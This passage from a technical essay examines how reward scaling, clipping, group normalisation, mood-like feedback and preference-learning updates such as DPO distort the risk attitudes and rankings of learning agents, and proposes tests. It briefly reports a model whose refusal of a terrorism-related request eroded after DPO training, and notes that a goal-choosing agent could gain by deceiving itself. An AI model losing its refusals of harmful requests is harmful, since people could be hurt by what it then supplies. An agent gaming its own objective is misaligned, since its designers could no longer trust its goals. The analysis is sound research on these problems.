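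This estimate depends on whether the models act on the chances of success they state. A model that says 70% but has learned to treat this as 50% would wrongly appear risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues reply that the stated chances predict the models' decisions well, but they would also do so if a model consistently discounted its own claims. The instructions also told the models that accepting and failing was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be "more judicious in the future", so some of their caution may come from following instructions. A better experiment would drop this instruction and tell the models how they would have done on the offers they declined. The experimenters already have these results, because they chose the tasks from those that the models had either solved or failed in advance.

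Other experiments found that language models react too little to losses. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two equally good options. At the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after about 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. The models almost always began with the option labelled X and then stuck with it. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro Preview on long tasks and found that in 38 of them the agent explored too little and settled early on a poor strategy. These models are no longer the newest, but the results suggest that testers should swap the order of the options, because a model that sticks with whatever it tries first will look risk-averse when the safe option comes first and risk-seeking when the risky one does.

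The hot stove effect is a more obvious danger for agents that write down lessons for later use. If an agent tries the +1 or −1 option once, loses, and records "avoid this option", every later run that reads the note starts like a learner that has already given up on the option. Some agent designs do include notes of this type. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), for example, compares factual records of past attempts with guidance that a model has written from them, including a type headed "Avoidance Rules". However, agents may not follow such notes. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) found that game-playing agents accumulated memories and reflections without reliably changing their behaviour.

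Keeping the original records makes a wrong lesson easier to correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model keeps rewriting its experience into general lessons, the lessons first help and then get worse, sometimes until the agent does worse than it would with no memory. Agents that could choose what to do with their records kept most of them in their original form and were twice as accurate as agents that had to rewrite them. *Sentry* (2026) recommends storing a lesson from a failure only after the agent has verified that the suggested recovery works, and showing it only when a similar failure occurs. An agent that obeys a warning against a risky option won't gather evidence that the warning is wrong. The warning should therefore include how often the agent tried the option and the reward each time, and the designer should schedule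 occasional new tries wherever a loss would be tolerable.

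## Keep reward scaling and mood-like feedback from changing the goal

An agent can try every option often enough and still learn the wrong preferences if the training system alters the rewards before the agent learns from them. Many systems divide each reward by a running measure of how much recent rewards have varied. The agent then learns from a number that depends on its past rewards as well as the current one.

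Scaling rewards helps because a neural network adjusts its parameters in proportion to its errors, and errors grow with the size of the rewards. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, show that with ordinary gradient descent, doubling the numbers a network has to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers. In their tests on 57 Atari games with unscaled rewards, the typical size of an update varied more than a millionfold between games, so no single step size suited them all.

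### How clipping creates a risk attitude

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble with equal chances of +3 and −1. The gamble has a mean of 1, so a risk-neutral agent should take it. But the training system divides every reward by the running standard deviation and then clips the result to the range −1 to 1.

| Running deviation | Sure 0.5 becomes | +3 becomes | −1 becomes | Average of the gamble | Choice |
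|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Sure amount |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | Gamble |

For a deviation s between 1 and 3, the gamble's certainty equivalent in the original units is (s − 1)/2, which rises from 0 to the true mean of 1. The agent switches to the gamble when s passes 2. It therefore looks cautious after a quiet period and risk-neutral after a volatile one, although it has no risk coefficient and uses the correct odds.

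Clipping is more dangerous when it hides a loss. An option that pays +1 with probability 95% and otherwise loses 100 has a mean of −4.05. Clipping at a deviation of 1 raises the average to +0.90, so the agent accepts the option.

DQN, a system that learned to play many Atari games, clipped all rewards to this range without dividing them first. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, this makes an agent maximise how often it is rewarded instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and a pellet earns far less, but clipping turned both into +1, so the agent got no more reward for a ghost than for a pellet. An agent trained on the unclipped rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

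Training on unclipped rewards did not always lead to higher scores. In Time Pilot, the agent trained on them learned to shoot a mothership quickly and advance to the next level, while the agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents planning only about a dozen seconds ahead. In this game, clipping happened to compensate for that short planning horizon.

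### When rescaling is harmless

Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how a risk-neutral agent ranks its options. For example, dividing by a deviation of 3 reduces the value of the sure amount from 0.5 to 0.17 and that of the unclipped gamble from 1 to 0.33, so the gamble is still worth twice as much.

An entropic agent needs an extra correction. If it applies a coefficient θ to rewards divided by s, its effective coefficient in the original units is θ/s. Suppose the trading program uses θ = 0.2 on scaled rewards. When the running deviation s is 40, its effective coefficient is 0.005 and it accepts the flip of +12 or −10. When s is 10, its effective coefficient is 0.02 and it refuses. So even if the designer fixes θ in the code, the program behaves like the one with the moving θ. The designer can correct this by stating θ in the original units and multiplying it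 by s whenever the system divides the rewards by s.

Subtracting a running mean is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose it can collect a reward of 2 and stop, or collect 0.9 in each of three rounds, for a total of 2.7. If the system subtracts 1 per round, the totals become 1 and −0.3, and the agent stops too early.

Comparing rewards that were scaled at different times causes errors even without clipping. If option A gave a reward of 2 when the deviation was 1, and option B gave 3 when the deviation was 3, the agent records scaled rewards of 2 and 1 and prefers A, the worse option. An agent that can predict the scale may even avoid a larger reward. Suppose it can receive 1 or 3 now, followed by five certain rewards of 1, and that receiving 3 raises the deviation from 1 to 2 for the later rewards. The scaled total is 6 if it takes the smaller reward and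 5.5 if it takes the larger, so the valuation is not monotone: increasing a reward can lower the total.

The same problem arises when a system scales each objective separately and then adds the results. Suppose a trade earns a profit of 10 but reduces safety by 1. Dividing by deviations of 10 for profit and 0.5 for safety gives a total of 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent declines. If a series of accidents then raises the safety deviation to 2, the total becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the agent accepts the same trade because the accidents have reduced the weight it gives to each unit of safety.

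### PopArt

van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt to give the network numbers of a convenient size without changing what it predicts. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network's estimate for an input x is

value(x) = σ × (w · h(x) + b) + μ

where h(x) is the output of the lower layers, w and b are the weights and offset of the last layer, and μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets. With each new target Y, the system updates these statistics at a rate β:

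μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ² = ν − μ²

If it stopped there, every estimate would change, including those for inputs that had nothing to do with Y. PopArt therefore also adjusts the last layer:

w_new = (σ / σ_new) × w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

Putting the new values into the first formula gives the old estimate for every input. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and the network's estimates are 0.5 for the sure amount and 1 for the gamble. A very large target then moves μ to 2 and σ to 4. Without the adjustment, the estimates would jump to 4 and 6, and the agent would choose the gamble over a guaranteed 3. With the adjustment, the last layer's outputs become −0.375 and −0.25, and the estimates remain 0.5 and 1. The rescaling therefore preserves every ranking, though the learning step that follows can still change any of them.

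The adjustment made a large difference in an experiment with rare large targets. Networks learned to convert binary numbers to decimal. The numbers went up to 1,023, except that every thousandth example was 65,535. A network without normalisation needed a small step size to remain stable on the large examples, and hardly improved between them. Normalising without the adjustment allowed faster learning, but each large example spoiled the estimates for the small ones. PopArt, which includes the adjustment, did much better than either.

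PopArt also limits the size of the normalised targets without clipping rewards, because an extreme target raises σ before the network learns from it. If β is 0.0001, no normalised target can exceed 100 in size. PopArt without clipping did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 Atari games. The median improvement was only 0.4%. Some games had large gains and others had large losses, so the main benefit is that the agent pursues the actual score.

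Later systems kept the method but limited the scale, σ, instead of the rewards. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) keeps σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 and updates the statistics at a rate of 0.0003. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) uses a range of 0.001 to 1,000 and keeps separate statistics for each value output. Separate statistics are safe if the agent converts the outputs back to the original units before comparing or adding them. *Return-based Scaling* also reports that with only one output, the Adam optimiser seems to cancel out many differences in scale, so an agent with a single objective may need less rescaling than its designer expects.

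### Groups of answers in language-model training

Language-model training often normalises rewards within small groups. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The system subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation come from the current group, so they don't accumulate over time, but they depend on the model's current performance.

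With groups of two, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference in reward. Suppose one way of answering earns a sure 0.5, and another earns +3 with probability 40% and otherwise −1. The second has the higher mean, 0.6, but loses 60% of comparisons with the first, so training favours the first. Larger groups weaken this effect because the standard deviation of their rewards varies less between groups.

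Even with very large groups, the division changes how much each prompt counts. If answers either pass or fail and the model passes with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it makes training, in effect, maximize the average of 2 arcsin(√p) across prompts instead of the average of p. Training would then work against a change that raised the pass rate on one prompt from 50% to 60% and lowered it on another from 99% to 95%, even though the average pass rate on the two would rise by 3 points. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

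### When good outcomes make later rewards look better

An agent's own learning rule can also change the scale. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, studied this in people, using a model in which pleasant surprises improve a person's mood and a good mood makes rewards seem larger. With r for the reward, v for the value the person expects and m for mood, the surprise is

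δ = r × f^m − v

After each outcome, v changes by αδ, and h, a running average of surprises, changes by η(δ − h). Mood is tanh(h), which keeps it between −1 and 1. If f is 1, mood doesn't affect how large rewards seem. If f is above 1, rewards seem larger in a good mood and smaller in a bad one.

A good mood then leads the person to expect too much. When the mood fades, the ordinary reward disappoints them, causing a bad mood and expectations that are too low. In simulations with a constant reward of 10, the expected value settled at 10 when f was 1 but kept swinging above and below 10 when f was 1.2.

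Eldar and Niv tested the first half of this cycle. Participants learned which of several slot machines paid 25 cents most often, then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then learned about new machines. At the end, they chose between machines from before and after the wheel that had the same chance of paying. Among people whose questionnaire answers suggested unstable moods, those who had won preferred the later machines, and those who had lost preferred the earlier ones. People with stable moods showed no such bias.

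This is the mixed-scale error from the example of options A and B. Mood multiplies all rewards at a given moment by the same factor, so it distorts comparisons between machines that participants learned about in different moods but need not affect comparisons between those they learned about in the same mood. Their estimates of how often each machine paid showed no corresponding bias, which suggests that the wheel changed how they valued the rewards, not their beliefs about the odds.

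The evidence is suggestive but limited. The analysis covered 56 people in two groups, and the effect on choices only just reached statistical significance in each group (P = 0.05). Brain scans of 25 of them showed a matching change in the response to rewards, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Full mood cycles appeared only in the simulations, and Eldar and Niv say that testing them would require following patients over time.

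An unstable mood may also make an agent's choices less consistent instead of changing its attitude to risk. In *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment*, people with less stable moods made more random choices, but their sensitivity to losses did not clearly differ. A tester who records only an agent's average certainty equivalent could therefore miss this type of feedback.

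### How much feedback an agent can tolerate

A linear version of the model, given here as an illustration, makes the stability condition easy to calculate. Mood now adds to the reward:

δ = r + fh − v

As before, v moves by αδ and h moves by η(δ − h). The parameter f has a different meaning here, since no feedback corresponds to f = 0. If the reward is constant, the only resting point is v = r and h = 0. Each round multiplies the area of any small region of errors around that point by

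1 − α + η(f − 1) + αη

For small learning rates, the errors die out when this is below 1, which means that

f < 1 + α/η − α

Feedback is safe if expectations catch up quickly enough compared with mood. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the limit on f is 1.4. Lowering α to 0.01, as a designer might do late in training to get more precise estimates, reduces the limit to 1.04. An agent with f = 1.3 would then be stable early in training and unstable later.

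A stable agent can still have poor estimates, because random rewards keep setting off new swings. In the last column of the table, the trading program takes its flip of +12 or −10 every round and learns the flip's value of 1 with α = 0.1 and η = 0.2.

| f | Size of the swings after one surprise | Standard deviation of the flip's estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halves about every 7 rounds | 2.5 |
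| 1 | Halves about every 17 rounds | 4.6 |
| 1.3 | Halves about every 69 rounds | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | Doubles about every 70 rounds | Grows without limit |

At f = 1.3, the program is below the stability limit, but its estimate is nearly four times as variable as it would be without feedback. It would value the flip below zero almost half the time, so a designer should keep f well below the limit.

In Eldar and Niv's own model, oscillation is certain if f is above

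exp((1/r) × (1 + α/η))

The formula treats learning as continuous, so it is only approximate for an agent that learns in steps. With equal rates and a reward of 10, the threshold is 1.22, but the simulations oscillated at 1.2. The threshold is about 7.4 with a reward of 1, and 1.02 with a reward of 100. Stating rewards in cents instead of dollars can therefore make a stable agent unstable. A running normaliser would also change the threshold as it changed the reward scale.

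Mood-like feedback can be useful because a series of pleasant surprises may mean conditions are improving generally. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* argues that moods make learning more efficient if they last only until expectations have caught up. If expectations never catch up, the mood doesn't end. For example, the learner described earlier that responds twice as strongly to good surprises as to bad ones values an option at 0.5 when the option's mean reward is 0.2. Its average surprise is therefore −0.3 for as long as it keeps choosing that option.

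A designer can get the benefit of mood and avoid the feedback loop by adding mood to the agent's forecast instead of its reward. The agent learns v from the actual reward, with δ = r − v, and predicts v plus some multiple of its mood h. Mood then affects the agent's beliefs, which later outcomes can correct, and the stability limit on f no longer applies.

### Goals that move with expectations

Some agents judge each outcome against what they expected. Economists often model a moving standard of this type as a stock of habit, which the agent can store in its augmented state. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes further and proposes that an agent could use its expectations to choose its own goals. It would pick the goal with the largest expected sum of future surprises, with later surprises counting for less. If the agent's estimates stay fixed while it calculates this, the sum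 simplifies to

U = V − V̂

where V is the reward the agent would really collect by pursuing the goal and V̂ is its current estimate of that reward.

The agent loses interest in a goal once it has learned to reach it, and it avoids goals that are too easy or too hard, since neither offers much pleasant surprise. This encourages it to learn a wide range of skills. It also gains nothing by making everything rewarding, because the surprise would disappear once it expected the extra reward.

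But these goals depend on errors in the agent's estimates. Suppose the trading program can choose between a market that it correctly values at 10 and one that it values at 1 but is actually worth 3. The expected surprises are 0 and 2, so it chooses the poorer market. Gershman also considers an objective that gives weight k to value and 1 − k to surprise. The program then chooses the richer market if k is above about 0.22, but a designer would need a different weight for different estimates.

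An agent that overrates an option has a negative expected surprise and will tend to avoid information that could correct its estimate. Gershman uses this to explain why some people avoid genetic tests. The protection against self-deception is also incomplete, because an agent that could lower V̂ without affecting V would increase U by the same amount. Gershman replies that inflating surprises, for instance by learning more slowly, would reduce value, but this deters the agent only if it performs worse as a result. He describes the framework as "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm", and the paper reports no experiments with such an agent.

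Preferences can also drift without any reward. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built an agent that comes to prefer whatever it has often experienced. On an unchanging grid, the agent settled in a small area and grew more confident in its preference for it. When the grid kept changing, the agent kept exploring. The researchers acknowledge that preferences formed this way may conflict with objective goals. Nothing in the method makes the agent prefer the area its designer would have chosen.

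### Changing priorities under one fixed goal

In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) let an agent change its priorities while its overall goal stays fixed. The agent moves around a three-by-three grid where it can collect fruit or batteries. They first trained a controller to act on any mixture of two objectives, achievement and energy, and then froze it. A second network, rewarded only for survival, learned which mixture to use in each situation.

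The agent survived for 14.97 steps on average, compared with 12.88 for the best fixed mixture and 14.53 for the better of two handwritten rules. An agent trained directly for survival lasted 16.00 steps but collected hardly any fruit (0.09 per game, against 1.37).

When the agent gave nearly all the weight to energy, it kept doing so for 2.96 steps on average. The figure for achievement was 2.46, while intermediate mixtures lasted only about 1.1 to 1.2 steps. The second network receives only the current state and no history, so the priorities last because the situation that produced them lasts, although this can look like a mood. The shifts in priority therefore reflect changes in the agent's circumstances rather than changes in its preferences. For example, in 93% of the states where it gave nearly all the weight to achievement, there were no batteries left.

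Unlike self-chosen goals, these priorities are tied to a fixed goal, but it has to be the right one. The second network received no reward for collecting fruit, and a controller that always put achievement first collected 1.99 fruits per game, about 45% more. Liu and colleagues trained the second network to favor collecting fruit only as far as it helped the agent survive, so a principal who wanted fruit would have to include it in that network's reward.

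## Limit what a learning step may change

Even with PopArt, each learning step can change an agent's rankings, because many options usually share the same parameters. A designer who wants an order-preserving update therefore has to decide which rankings must survive it. There are three obvious candidates:

- Rankings of sure outcomes. A sure 2 should stay above a sure 1, whatever the agent learns.
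- Dominance between gambles. Gamble X first-order dominates gamble Y if, for every amount, X is at least as likely as Y to pay that amount or more. For example, an even chance of +13 or −10 dominates the trading program's flip of +12 or −10.
- The standing of an option that new evidence favours. If the agent learns that y is better than z, then y should not lose value.

The last of these sounds trivial, but common training methods violate it.

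### How a favoured option can lose value

The earlier linear example had one feature per option. Suppose each option instead has two features, and its score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its own learned weight. Option y has features (1, 0) and option z has features (2, 1). To learn that y is better than z, the agent changes its weights by k times the difference y − z, which is (−1, −1), so both weights fall by k. This lowers the score of y by k and the score of z by 2k + k = 3k. The step raises y by 2k relative to z, as it should, but it also lowers y's own score.

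In general, the step changes the score of y by

k × y·(y − z) = k × (|y|² − y·z)

where y·z is the inner product (multiply matching features and add) and |y|² is the squared length of y. So y keeps its value only if y·z is no greater than |y|². In the example y·z is 2 and |y|² is 1. Similarly, z does not gain value as long as y·z is no greater than |z|², which is 5 here.

If all options have feature vectors of the same length, both conditions hold, because an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* proves that with only two options, this is also the exact condition when the model retrains fully instead of taking one step: either the two options have identical features, or their inner product does not exceed the smaller squared length.

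In a neural network, the gradient of a score (how strongly the score responds to each parameter) takes the place of these fixed features. Bareilles and colleagues prove the corresponding result for small steps. But gradients change throughout training, so the designer can't just set their lengths once.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) finds the same entanglement in losses used for language models, and suggests weighting the two responses so that their gradients have equal length. In the example, z is √5 times as long as y, so the agent would move along y − z/√5 instead of y − z. The score of y then rises by about 0.11k, and the score of z falls by about 0.24k.

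### What training on comparisons guarantees

Bareilles and colleagues study a broad class of methods that fit scores to comparisons. Each method minimises a loss that depends on the data only through differences between pairs of scores, plus an optional term that discourages extreme parameters. The class includes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Generalized Bradley–Terry models, in which a person can also say how much better one option is.

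The guarantee described in the first section, which they call local pairwise monotonicity, concerns only the gap between the two scores. If the model has settled at a strict minimum of its loss, a new comparison with a tiny weight ε changes the gap by approximately

ε × α × gᵀH⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the gap, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, and α is positive whenever the new comparison pushes the gap wider. H describes how sharply a change in each direction raises the loss on the old data. At a strict minimum, a change in any direction raises that loss, so the whole expression is positive unless g is zero.

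Even this guarantee does not hold for some methods. IPO, for example, moves the gap between y and z towards 1, so if y already leads z by 3, training the model again to prefer y shrinks the lead.

Designers who want more than a wider gap have to meet stricter conditions.

| What should happen after "y is better than z" | A sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| The gap widens, for a tiny added weight | A strict minimum, and a loss that always rewards a wider gap |
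| The gap widens, however many such comparisons arrive | Scores linear in the parameters, with a strongly convex penalty |
| y rises and z falls | Every option responds to its own push at least as much as to a push on any other |
| y gains on every other option | A separate, unshared score for each option |

The condition in the third row must hold for every possible response to a prompt. The number of responses grows exponentially with their length, and Bareilles and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that any language model meets the condition. In their experiments with Llama models, the base versions behaved somewhat better than those already trained to follow instructions, but this pattern was not robust. They also worry that people who supply the comparisons have a reason to misreport their preferences if they notice that praising y lowers y.

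The condition in the last row is much stricter than requiring equal lengths. Suppose y is (1, 0), z is (0.6, 0.8) and a third option c is (0.8, −0.6), all of length 1. The weights start at (1, 0), and the agent takes a step with k = 1. It chooses options with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores, as a language model does.

| Option | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
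|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1.0 | 1.4 | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| z | 0.6 | 0.2 | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| c | 0.8 | 1.6 | 32.9% | 48.4% |

The step raised the favoured option's score and widened its lead over z, but the agent now chooses it slightly less often because c's score rose more.

In language models this is known as likelihood displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it as training that raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's but lowers it in absolute terms. It cites a case from Razin and colleagues in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but could comply after DPO training moved probability away from refusals. The risk seems greatest when the two responses in a pair are similar. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference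 Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that a single step behaves as intended when the responses are independent, and suggests that spillover between responses with similar meanings may explain the displacement.

DPO's loss may be part of the cause. DPO is meant to keep a model close to a reference version of itself. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss also solves a different optimization problem, in which the penalty for moving away covers only the responses in the training data. If a response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the solutions to that problem reduce both responses in a pair to at most 1/e (about 37%) of their original probability.

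The 37% figure comes from DPO's penalty, t ln t, where t is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. This penalty is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 37%. Pipano and colleagues replace it with (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, and report less displacement and competitive performance in tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on the preferred response's probability. Under the same conditions, the new penalty raises that limit from 37% to 100% of the original probability, so the response may keep its probability but cannot gain any.

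Another approach is to treat the preferred and rejected responses differently. *ACPO* (2026) tracks the scores of both in models that handle images and text. Under DPO, the preferred response's score rose briefly and then fell. A constraint that acted mostly on the rejected response kept the preferred response's score fairly steady.

### Models that generalise and stay monotone

A model with a separate score for each option avoids all this, but it learns nothing about options that nobody has compared. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* looks for models that can learn about such options and still be monotone, meaning that an option's score never falls when someone adds a comparison that favours it as strongly as possible, or strengthens an existing comparison in its favour. Its models are linear and may include a prior belief that similar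 options deserve similar scores.

One safe design puts each option in a single group and gives it a feature that no other option has. For example, a video's score could be its channel's score plus a smaller adjustment for that video. A new comparison can then change the scores of other videos on the channel, but it never lowers the score of the preferred video.

Private features also help in the first example. If y and z each have their own private feature of size s, y becomes (1, 0, s, 0) and z becomes (2, 1, 0, s). Their inner product is still 2, but the squared length of y rises to 1 + s², so y no longer loses value when s is at least 1. However, the larger the private features are, the less the agent can learn about one option from another.

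The guarantee can fail when two safe designs are combined. The paper gives an example with five options and two groupings, each safe on its own. When the model uses both groupings at once, a favoured option can lose value. A designer who groups gambles by market and also by size would have to check the combination. In simulations with random features, monotonicity was common when there were many features per option and rare when there were many options per feature.

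Monotone models can learn well. On simulated data, the model with groups needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy than the model with separate scores. But the simulation matched the model's assumptions, so the advantage may be smaller for real preferences.

### When old rankings can survive new ones

These results concern the favoured option. Whether the agent keeps its other rankings is partly a question of logic, and researchers in databases and artificial intelligence have studied it without reference to training.

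Chomicki and Song, in *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision*, start from an old set of preferences and a new one. A monotonic revision keeps every old preference, while an overriding revision lets a new preference replace an old one that contradicts it. Keeping both sets may be impossible even when no new preference directly contradicts an old one. For example, if the old preferences are a over b and c over d, and the new ones are b over c and d over a, the four together form a cycle.

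The problem disappears if each set of preferences ranks all options, with ties allowed, as any numerical score does. Chomicki and Song prove that two such rankings always combine into a third if they don't contradict each other. If the scores u and u₀ represent the two rankings, any sum au + bu₀ with positive a and b represents the combined one.

A learning step in the linear model is a sum of this kind, because it adds k × u₀ to the old score, where u₀(x) = x·(y − z) for each option x. The agent was supposed to learn one comparison, but u₀ ranks all the options. In the example with c, u₀ is 0.4 for y, −0.4 for z and 0.8 for c, so it ranks c above y. This contradicts the agent's old ranking, and nobody told the agent that c is better than y.

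A designer who wants to keep y above c can either limit the size of the step or change its direction. The lead of y over c was 0.2 and shrinks by 0.4k, so y stays above c if k is below 0.5. Limiting the step size works for any list of strict rankings, but the losses from many small steps add up. Changing the direction removes the part of the step that shrinks this lead, so the weights move by k × (0.6, −0.2) instead of k × (0.4, −0.8). The scores of y and c then both rise by 0.6k, which keeps the lead the same at any step size. The score of z also rises, but only by 0.2k, so y still gains on z.

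When old and new preferences conflict, the agent has to give some up. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, borrow from the theory of belief revision, which studies how to accept new information while giving up as little as possible. In their model, the old preferences form a strict ranking, and the agent must accept the new ones. It keeps every comparison between neighbours in the old ranking that is not part of a cycle with the new preferences. It then goes through the remaining comparisons in a fixed order of priority and restores each one that doesn't create a cycle. Comparisons with equal priority are restored together or not at all.

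The trading program at θ = 0.005 values its flip at 0.70, so it ranks a sure 1 first, then the flip, then a sure 0.5, then a sure 0. Suppose its principal says that it should refuse the flip, which puts the sure 0 above the flip. This new preference forms a cycle with two old ones, the flip over the sure 0.5 and the sure 0.5 over the sure 0, so the program can keep only one of those two.

- If it keeps the flip over 0.5, its new ranking is 1, 0, the flip, 0.5. It now prefers nothing to a sure 0.5.
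- If it keeps 0.5 over 0, its new ranking is 1, 0.5, 0, the flip.

Both results are free of cycles and include the principal's instruction. The logic alone can't choose between them, so the designer has to give rankings of sure amounts the highest priority. Haret and Wallner prove that any revision rule that meets their four postulates behaves as if it followed some such order of priority. (Two of the postulates apply only when further information leaves open the combinations of old comparisons that the earlier information allowed.)

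### Let history move only θ

The program reaches the second ranking without any explicit priorities if it raises θ to 0.02. The flip is then worth −0.20, below the sure 0, and the values of the sure amounts don't change. This suggests designing the agent so that θ in the entropic formula is the only part of how it values gambles that its history can change. Rankings of sure outcomes and dominance between gambles then stay the same, however much θ changes.

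The proof for sure outcomes takes one line. If X always pays x, then

CE = −(1/θ) ln exp(−θx) = x

for every θ, so a larger sure amount always has a larger certainty equivalent.

For dominance, suppose X dominates Y. A single random number, uniform between 0 and 1, can determine the payoff of both gambles, with 0.3 giving each gamble's 30th percentile payoff. This leaves the odds of each gamble unchanged, and X now always pays at least as much as Y. If θ is positive, exp(−θ × payoff) is therefore never larger for X than for Y, and neither is its average. The certainty equivalent is −(1/θ) ln of that average, which falls as the average rises, so X's is at least as high as Y's. If θ is negative, both steps reverse direction and the conclusion is the same. At θ = 0 the certainty equivalent is the mean, and X's mean is at least as high as Y's.

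The mean-variance shortcut fails this test. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) shows that a certainty equivalent of this form adds up over independent gambles and never favours extra spread around the same mean. But the shortcut values the earlier lottery ticket, which cannot lose money, at about 26 when θ is 0.001 and −69 when θ is 0.005. After a few losses, the agent could therefore learn to turn the ticket down.

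Other families would also pass, because the certainty equivalent from any strictly increasing utility function is monotone (*Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time*, 2017). The agent's history could therefore determine which of several such functions it uses. The entropic family is preferable because its values also add up over independent gambles. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) proves that every valuation that respects dominance and adds up in this way is a weighted average of entropic certainty equivalents with different coefficients. Those weights could also depend on history without violating dominance. But an agent that mixed more than one coefficient would depart from its own plans even if the weights were fixed, since Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem allows only a single θ.

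The rule works only if the agent's design enforces it. If one network predicts the value of each gamble directly, an update meant to change only θ can change the agent's preferences in any way. The designer should instead have the network predict the odds of each payoff, and calculate the certainty equivalent from those odds with a fixed formula. Learning can still change which gambles the agent believes are dominated, as it should when the evidence about the odds changes, but the agent will never prefer a gamble it believes is dominated. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) derives planning equations for exponential utility that resemble the ordinary risk-neutral ones, so this restriction does not require an entirely new kind of planner.

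Learning from evidence that favours an option can still lower that option's value. This doesn't happen when the evidence favours a gamble over a sure amount, because the agent then lowers θ, which never makes the gamble worth less. But suppose the evidence favours a half-size flip (+6 or −5) over the full one. At θ = 0.005, the half-size flip is worth 0.424 and the full one 0.698, so the agent has to raise θ. At θ = 0.02, they are worth 0.198 and −0.200, so the half-size flip ranks above the full one but below a sure 0.3, which it used to beat. Raising θ only to 0.012 would also have reversed the order of the two flips, at 0.319 and 0.276, and kept the half-size flip above 0.3. The agent should therefore change θ no more than the evidence requires.

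This rule does not protect an agent's plans, because it governs only how the agent ranks gambles at one moment. The program that planned to take the flip after a loss and then refused it was following the rule throughout, and so was the one that preferred not to receive an extra 0.5. The designer therefore still needs recursive valuation to protect plans, as well as a limit on how fast caution may rise with reward.

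The rule does not protect choices between gambles when neither dominates the other, either. If one gamble has the higher mean and the other has the better worst outcome, their order reverses at some positive θ. The designer can protect some of these choices by limiting the range of θ. To keep the program's flip acceptable, the designer only has to check the top of the range, and a ceiling of 0.016 is low enough. When comparing two gambles, checking both ends of the range is not enough, because their order can reverse within the range and then reverse back.

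## Test the finished agent

A design can limit θ and learning steps, but training can still produce an agent that departs from the design. The agent itself therefore needs testing, first with learning switched off and then with it on.

The tester needs a written statement of what the agent is supposed to do, because the same behaviour can be correct for one design and wrong for another. For example, an agent with a fixed goal for its total reward should make the same choice after any two histories that leave it with the same total and prospects. An agent built on Haskell's recursion may choose differently after those histories, as long as it planned to.

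| Test | What counts as failure | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the same gamble after different reward histories | The certainty equivalent changes in a way the design does not allow | Different stock, rounds left or beliefs; the wording of the history |
| Compare a plan with the later act | The agent abandons a plan it preferred, although nothing happened that the plan had not covered | New information; a forgotten plan; indifference |
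| Offer a commitment | The agent pays to remove one of its own later options | The commitment also saves effort or keeps others from interfering |
| Repeat the tests after further learning | A ranking that the designer meant to protect has reversed | Practice; memory of the first test; a change in beliefs |

### The same gamble after a different past

In the basic version of this test, described earlier, the tester gives two copies of the agent the same outcomes in a different order. If the agent's choices are partly random, the tester learns very little from one pair of copies. Suppose the agent accepts the flip of +12 or −10 in 60% of runs after one history and in 50% after the other. The tester needs about 385 runs for each history to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs would be expensive with people but are feasible with software,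 which is easy to copy.

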